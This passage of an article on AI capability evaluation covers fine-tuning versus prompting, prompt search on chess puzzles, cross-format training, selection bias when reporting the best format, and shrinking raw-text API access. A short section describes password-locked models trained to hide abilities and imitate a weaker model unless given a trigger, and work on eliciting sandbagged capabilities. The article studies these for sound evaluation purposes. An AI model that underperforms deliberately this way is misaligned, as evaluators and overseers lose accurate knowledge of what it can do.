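The best-of-N method is another reason for doubt, because if the model rarely proposes a good move in the turn-by-turn layout, even its best proposals may be poor training examples. Roger asked whether high-quality moves from another source would have given the same result. Chapman wrote that the gap appeared even with the training data held constant, but this may mean only that the positions were the same.

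The post now has the narrower title that Roger suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024). Another commenter agreed that the original title was overstated, and thought trying very hard at fine-tuning might still bring out abilities more efficiently than trying very hard at prompting.

The narrower claim is still a problem for evaluators. A developer who had fine-tuned only a turn-by-turn version would have underestimated the model, and an outsider could have got a better result by putting the whole game into one message. But the study doesn't rule out that more training would have closed the gap, and the second-hand report that 100 examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of the instruct version suggests that it might. Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, though Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, found the prompt experiments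 more convincing.

### Hidden abilities that fine-tuning recovers

Roger's own study had found fine-tuning much more effective. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models so that they would know what there was to recover. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they fine-tuned these models without the password.

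On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while on MMLU it took a few hundred. Results were similar when a particular question-and-answer layout replaced the password. Fine-tuning can therefore recover at least some abilities that otherwise appear only in the right format.

Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, accuracy often stayed far below what the locked model achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any examples. This often worked, but it was slow or failed when the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Chapman's best-of-N training is closer to reinforcement learning than to training on good examples, which may explain much of the difference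 between the two studies.

Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a skill locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than one that is naturally hard to elicit. They had trained most of their models specifically on the hidden skill, which may have made it more accessible than a skill learned in pretraining. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

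*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with password-protected abilities. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing solved examples and writing the start of the model's reply worked reasonably well, but directly changing the model's internal activity was ineffective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on correct examples as the most widely adopted method.

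A quick recovery is good evidence that the ability was already there, but a failed recovery, like a failed prompt, is harder to interpret. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance a pretrained model was missing. *Bits That Count* measures how much generalizable information a model learns during training. A few bits from a single example can elicit a large part of an ability the model already has, while teaching a new ability takes far more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind this measure.

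### Training in one format and testing in another

Fine-tuning on one wording often makes a model less sensitive to other wordings. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained three Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the test used ten others with the same meaning. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for ranking relevant passages near the top. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across the ten test instructions:

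| Qwen3 size | Before fine-tuning | After training on a short instruction | After training on a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction. Training cut this sensitivity by about two thirds or more. The largest model's scores already varied little, and neither of its changes in sensitivity is distinguishable from zero. But its two trained versions differ reliably from each other, so the choice of training instruction can affect how well a model handles other wordings. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

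*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports a similar result with small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy differed sharply between three prompt versions when the models relied on solved examples. The gap disappeared after the models were fine-tuned on one version.

These studies mostly changed the wording, and the wording effects in Chapman's single-block prompts disappeared too. A larger change of format can be harder to overcome. *SATQuest* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on logic problems written in mathematical notation. The model hardly improved on equivalent problems told as stories or written in DIMACS, a bare format made for computer programs. On DIMACS problems, it tended to write long, faulty reasoning, as if it had learned a style suited only to the mathematical version. The training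 run was small, so a longer one might have helped more with the other formats.

However, matching the test format to the training format doesn't always help. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models did best on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, when the prompt matched the format of their fine-tuning data. On the programming test HumanEval, they did better with a simpler prompt that didn't match. HumanEval's questions already contain function headers and docstrings, and the researchers suggest that extra text around them only adds noise.

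### Training on several formats at once

If a skill learned in one format doesn't carry over to others, a developer can train on several formats. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning generalizes well when the training data contain varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of varied question formats more directly.

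The researchers took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice tests and rewrote each one as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each question had three paraphrases in every format, and a model solved the question in that format if it got at least two of the three right. The researchers split the questions into training and test sets before rewriting them, so no version of a test question appeared in the training data.

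These are the results for GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model. The second row is a control with as much training data as the third and fourth, but only in multiple-choice form. For the fourth row, the researchers chose the 30% of questions on which the untrained model's results varied most between formats.

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Multiple choice | Open questions |
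|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| Random 30% of questions in four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 51.6% | 30.7% |
| Chosen 30% of questions in four formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by more than five points but did not improve the score on open questions. An evaluator who fine-tuned and tested the model only on multiple-choice questions would have seen the improvement and missed that it was limited to that format. Adding the other formats for 30% of the questions improved scores on all four formats, so the variety must have helped in a way that extra multiple-choice practice didn't.

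The scores in the first column overstate the models' knowledge, because a model that answered true/false questions at random would still get about half of them right. The gain on open questions is better evidence, since random answers to those are rarely correct.

Even after training in all four formats, GLM4-9B solved fewer than one in five questions in every format. Using a larger model helped more than training did. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% in all four formats without this training and 31.1% with it. Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern as GLM4-9B, rising from 6.7% to 13.4% with full training but only to 6.8% with the multiple-choice control.

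The benefit was smaller on questions unrelated to the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's score by 1.2 points on open questions, 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.1 on true/false. Much of the improvement in the main experiment may therefore be specific to the kind of question the model was trained on.

### Searching for a better prompt

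Prompt search doesn't change a model's weights, so testers can use it on commercial models they can't fine-tune. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared six search programs on eight models. They used 1,118 Lichess puzzles, half for the search and half for the test. Each puzzle took one to five moves, and a model solved it only if it matched the reference solution at every move.

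All searches started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Some programs rewrote the instruction, some added solved examples and some did both. GEPA, for instance, has another model revise the prompt based on a description of what went wrong. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds rules or examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not one of the eight models, proposed the changes for the programs that needed a second model.

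The scores below are averages over three runs, and the last column refers to the best search program for each model.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best search result | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes |
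| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | No |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points and overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark. The ranking of these three models therefore depends on whether they all get the same plain instruction or each gets a good prompt found by search.

The other significant gains are only 10 or 11 puzzles each. The researchers didn't correct for testing dozens of combinations, so DeepSeek's single significant result could be luck. Choosing the best of six programs by test score also adds a little selection bias.

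Flash Lite's best prompts were short and consisted mostly of solved examples. A program that only adds examples raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. Luna normally wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, a length that suggests most of it was reasoning. Examples that go straight to the answer may have discouraged this reasoning.

Prompts also transferred unevenly between models. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it wasn't written for. The average score rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt found for Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven others. It brought DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the best average from the searches run for DeepSeek. Six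 search programs had missed this better prompt, so others may remain untried.

The gains on puzzles didn't clearly carry over to play. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish from ten starting positions. Flash Lite's average regret fell from 56 to 53 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which could easily be chance, and the other two models showed no significant improvement either.

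In all of these searches, the prompts for the text-writing models gave the position as a FEN with a list of legal moves and asked for the answer in JSON. The search programs could change the instruction and the examples, but they never tried a game record. We therefore can't tell from these results whether any of these models would play better by continuing a PGN, the format that had made a large difference for OpenAI's older models.

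The fixed part of the prompt also asked for a move "without reasoning", and five of the eight models wrote only 12 to 15 tokens per move with the starting prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about 940 and solved 55% of the puzzles. It is a stronger model than Flash Lite, so reasoning doesn't explain all of the difference between their scores. Still, that difference is far larger than any gain from the searches.

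Search programs can vary the format as well. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) describes a program that changes content and format together. It found better prompts than programs that changed only the content. Such a program could try game records as a format if someone supplied the moves leading up to each puzzle, as Carlini did for his Lichess positions in 2023.

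## How to choose formats for a capability evaluation

Fine-tuning and search programs don't reliably find the right format, so the evaluator has to decide which formats to try, how to choose among them and which score to report. The right procedure depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what a model can do or what it will do for its users.

### Maximum ability or deployed behaviour

To find out how a model behaves in a product, a tester should use the product's system message and chat template, with questions that real users typed, including badly worded ones.

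To find out what a model can do, a tester looks for the highest score that a determined user could get. The first results determine how thorough that search needs to be. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to any model that can find the security flaw in more than half of a set of programs. If a model finds 70% of the flaws in plain chat, the tester can stop, because the score is already over the limit. If it finds 30%, the tester has to check whether another format would bring it above 50%.

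The choice of format also depends on who the determined user is. Britain's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An outsider who can reach a model only through a chat interface can't send it a raw document. A high score with raw text would then show what the developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, could get from the model, while the outsider might get less.

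### Where people write the task down

To find a pretraining-native format, a tester can look for documents that people write containing both the task and its answer. Chess moves appear in game records, Python functions in source files, and diagnoses in published case reports, after the symptoms and test results. Other tasks have no obvious document. The closest match for planning a dinner for a vegan, a toddler and two people with nut allergies is probably a question on a cooking forum, and a chat message is about as close to that as any other format.

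Security flaws appear in code reviews, records of code changes and public warnings about bugs, but these documents often give away the answer. A warning headed "Buffer overflow in parse_header" names both the flaw and the function, so a model that continues it well may not have found the flaw itself. The tester has to remove such clues or put the same ones in every format.

A few formats that differ in kind will usually reveal more than dozens of variations in punctuation. For the security flaws, a first comparison could use these four:

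| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Native document | A source file, then the start of a reviewer's comment: "The security flaw in this file is" |
| Chat request | A message with the same file and the request "Find the security flaw in this file." |
| Document inside a chat message | A message with the file and the unfinished comment, and a request to finish the comment |
| Few-shot prompt | Three other files, each with a comment naming its flaw, then the file and the unfinished comment |

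All four tell the model that there is a flaw, so they'd need new wording if the test also included files without one. The native document and the message that contains it have nearly the same text, so if a model scores very differently on them, the chat template is the likely cause.

The chat versions need as much care as the document version, or the comparison will exaggerate the effect of the format. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question. It also says that the prompt's style may influence the reply, so removing markdown from the prompt can reduce the markdown in the answer.

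The type of answer can vary too. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes what the AI Security Institute learned from months of automatically scored tests. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but adding open-ended ones gives a more complete picture of what a model can do.

### Reading the replies first

Before running the full test, the tester should read about twenty replies in each format. If 15% of a format's replies are unreadable, a sample of twenty has a 96% chance of including at least one. A better grading script, a longer token limit or a clearer request for the answer may fix the problem.

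Researchers at the AI Security Institute use a checklist for elicitation experiments. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, and look for egregious failures they can fix. They also try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning, and report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A format that worked in last year's evaluation is a reasonable candidate for this year's, but it still needs testing.

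METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published an example protocol for measuring risks from autonomous systems. METR (2024) suggests that the protocol's elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. An accompanying guide includes advice on estimating capabilities when elicitation may have fallen short, and a list of checks on whether the results are meaningful. It also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they treat real failures as accidents of the test set-up.

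A reply that hits the token limit may have failed because the limit was too low or because the model was stuck. If the model finishes when given twice as many tokens, the limit was the problem. If it keeps repeating itself without finishing, it should get no credit.

### Why the best of ten formats looks too good

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% in each of ten formats, so the choice between them makes no difference. With 200 questions, the standard error of each measured score is:

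SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035

The standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. Some of the ten scores will be above 60% by luck and others below, so a tester who reports the highest will nearly always overstate the model's accuracy. If the ten errors were independent, the highest score would be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 5.3 points, and the tester would report about 65% for a model that gets 60% right.

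In practice the errors are not independent, because every format uses the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and no format gains on the others. Luck can separate two formats only on questions that the model gets right in one and wrong in the other. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two formats, the bias is roughly:

bias ≈ c(k) · SE · √(1 − ρ)

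Here c(k) is the average highest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. For two equally accurate formats, the share of questions with different results is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If that share is 10%, ρ is about 0.8, and the bias is less than half as large as with independent errors:

| Formats tried | Bias with independent errors (points) | Bias when any two formats differ on 10% of questions (points) |
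|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 3.4 |

The bias will be larger on hard questions if their results depend more on the wording, as Hua and colleagues found on GPQA. Sharing the questions also doesn't correct for an unusually easy or hard set, so every score still has a standard error of 3.5 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

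A tester can remove the selection bias by choosing the format on one set of questions, the development set, and measuring the reported score on another, held-out set. The luck that helped a format win on the development set doesn't carry over. In the example, the winner would score 60% on average on the held-out questions, whichever format it was. The reported score is less precise, though, because it uses fewer questions. With 400 questions in total, setting aside half for the choice raises the standard error from 2.4 to 3.5 points.

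The split protects the result only if the tester reports the score for the format chosen on the development questions. A tester who switches to another format because it did better on the held-out questions has used those questions as development data. All versions of a question, and all questions about the same passage, should also be on the same side of the split.

The development set can often be smaller than the test set, because the bias is largest when the formats are about equally good and the choice hardly matters. When one format is much better, a small sample is almost always enough to identify it. For example, if one format is 20 points better than another and their results differ on 30% of questions, a development set of 50 questions would identify the better format more than 99% of the time.

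The tester should also run the other formats on the held-out questions and report the range of scores to show how much the result depends on the format, though chance also widens this range. Four equally good formats that differ on 10% of 200 shared questions would show a range of about three percentage points on average, so a range of that size isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to format.

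Published evaluations often lack even simpler statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends that safety evaluations report results for a number of attempts fixed in advance. Testers can likewise write down the list of formats, the grading rule and the size of the development set before seeing any scores. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a general protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards.

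### Maximum, mean or fixed format

Suppose two models get these invented scores on held-out questions, and the development set had picked the native document for model A and the few-shot prompt for model B:

| | Native document | Chat request | Document inside a chat message | Few-shot prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 52% | 70% | 72% | 67.0% |
| Model B | 66% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 65.5% |

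With the chosen formats, model A leads by 7 points. This is the right comparison for judging which model can solve more of the problems when prompted well.

With the chat request, model B leads by 12 points. A fixed format suits a company choosing a model for its customers, as long as the customers use that format. It also suits a developer tracking a series of similar models over time, because it prevents prompt improvements from affecting the scores. But a newer model may handle the old format differently, which can change its score even if the ability being tracked hasn't changed.

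The mean estimates how well a model would do for someone who picked one of the four formats at random. It favors models that score consistently across formats, and no single unusual format can determine the result. But it depends on which formats are included. Without the native document, model A's mean would be 64.7% and model B's 65.3%, so their order would reverse. If a company knows that 90% of its users send a plain request and 10% paste in a document with an unfinished comment, it can weight the scores accordingly. Model A would then get 53.8% and model B 64.1%.

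The maximum and the fixed-format score measure different things, and a tester who has run all four formats can report both without further testing. The mean is harder to interpret unless the formats are weighted by how often they are actually used.

### Should each model get its own best format?

An evaluation of maximum ability should give each model its own best format, even though using the same prompt for all of them may seem fairer. A prompt can suit one model and not another, much as an exam in French puts a student who speaks only German at a disadvantage. This happened with formats in the GPT-3 family and with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's chess prompt.

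If each model is tested in the format that suits it best, the search for that format has to be equally thorough for every model, with the same list of formats, the same development questions and the same number of attempts. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the tester's effort. A developer that spends a month improving the prompt for its own model and runs its rivals with a default prompt could easily gain several points. Buyers have reason to give each model its own format only if they are willing to rewrite their prompt for a new model.

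Developers' advice supports adapting prompts to the model. Anthropic publishes a separate prompting guide for each of its recent models. It tells users to assume that any technique that names a model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. For example, a long instruction against heavy formatting helps with some Claude models, but with Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less, it can suppress structure that the answer needs. OpenAI advises customers replacing a model to run representative requests on both the old and the new one.

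Results can change even when the model's name and the prompt stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how well GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and it recommended rerunning evaluations that used images. OpenAI had released both models three days earlier, so image tests run in those three days understated the models' abilities, and changing the prompt couldn't have fixed the problem. A published score should therefore include the test date and the exact model version.

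### Which commercial models still accept raw text

Outside evaluators can no longer try every format on the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Completions*, the reference page for its raw-text interface, lists only three older models, which the company planned to shut down in September 2026. By November, they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI had also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, including variants with "completions" in their names, to shut down on 23 October.

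This means nobody can repeat Acher's chess comparison through OpenAI's standard interface. GPT-4o, whose play improved greatly with Dynomight's prompts, is due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

OpenAI's newer models also give testers fewer settings to vary. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return token probabilities, which rules out cloze and letter scoring. It doesn't accept a custom temperature or let testers turn reasoning off. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

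Anthropic used to offer a partial substitute for raw text called prefill, in which the user writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" performance in some cases. Anthropic dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic, its 4.6 and later models return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply, while earlier models still accept such requests.

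Few of those earlier models remain. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a retirement date of 30 November 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 now has a successor that can reject prefill. Anthropic also removed the old raw-text interface from its Python library in August 2026. Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still send it raw text, and some hosting companies offer this as a service. Decart's *Create completion* describes an interface for "prompt-based clients and benchmark harnesses", with Kimi K2.6 as its example model, but the company labels the interface "legacy" and recommends chat for new applications.

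### Working inside a chat message

Without raw text or prefill, a tester can put the document in the user's message. This is also the replacement that Anthropic suggests for users who relied on prefill to resume an interrupted reply. They should quote the end of the earlier text and ask the model to continue from there. For a chess position, the message could be:

> Below is an unfinished chess game record. Copy it exactly, then add White's next move in the same notation.
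>
> 1\. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.

Asking the model to copy the text it is given helped GPT-4o at chess and several models at filling gaps in code. If the document is long, the tester can ask for a copy of only the last few lines. A clear instruction also matters, because Westerhoff and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do much worse when a document is pasted into a message without one than when it receives the same text in raw form.

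A tester can put solved examples in earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic rejects a prefilled reply only at the end of a request, so earlier assistant messages can still show questions answered in the right form. For answers that software has to read, Anthropic recommends its structured outputs feature, which makes the reply follow a given pattern. But such constraints can lower a score, as they did for one of the Japanese models that Sakai and colleagues tested, so a tester should treat a constrained format as one candidate among several.

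These methods don't show how much higher a closed model would have scored with raw text. Evaluators can estimate this by testing several open-weight models with both the raw document and a chat message that contains it. If each model scores about the same in both formats, the message is probably a fair substitute. But format effects vary so much between models that this is only weak evidence about a closed one. It would be better for the closed model's developer to run the raw version, since it controls the software that adds the chat template. If that isn't possible, the published result should list raw text as an untested format.

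### Is the search worth the trouble?

A tester can compare formats with a few hundred runs. Running four formats on 50 development questions takes 200 runs, and testing the best one on 200 held-out questions takes another 200. A tester who used all 400 runs on one format would get a more precise score, but possibly for the wrong format. Running the other three formats on the held-out questions adds 600 runs, which is still a small fraction of what a full FormatSpread search takes.

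The cost of testing several formats is a more serious objection for coding agents, which may work on a task for hours. A pilot on a few tasks can at least show whether edits apply correctly and whether a length limit cuts replies short. Those two problems caused some of the largest gaps between editing formats and harnesses. If a strong agent passes this check, the money is probably better spent on more tasks than on more formats.

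Another objection is that searching for the best format rewards memorization. Holding out questions from the same public test doesn't solve this, because the model may have memorized those too. The tester needs questions that are newer than the training data.

Comparing scores on old and new questions gives an idea of how much memory contributes. Suppose a model scores 70% with a native document and 55% in chat on an old public test, but 58% with the document and 54% in chat on new questions. The document's advantage is 15 points on the old questions and 4 on the new ones, so memory could account for up to 11 points. The new questions may differ in other ways, so a careful tester would try to match the two sets in subject and difficulty. The result on the new questions is safer to report as an estimate of ability.

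A third objection is that capable models no longer need any of this. Anthropic gives a similar reason for removing prefill, saying its models now follow instructions well enough that most uses don't require it. The uses it lists are mainly practical, such as getting valid JSON or skipping an introduction. It doesn't report scores on difficult tasks with and without prefill, so this is good evidence about readable replies but weaker evidence about maximum ability.

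The experiments on recent models mostly agree with Anthropic when prompts are short and the grader is tolerant. But format still mattered a lot for Claude Haiku 4.5 on long prompts, and the choice of prompt mattered a lot for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at chess. Easy tests, like Eliav's shorter recall prompts, can also hide the effect of format. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well, often because the scores were near the maximum.

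For a recent chat model with short questions, it is probably enough to test a few dozen hard questions in two formats, a plain request and a document inside a message, and to add formats only if the results differ. Base models, small models, very long prompts, unusual notation and strict rules for the answer justify the full comparison.
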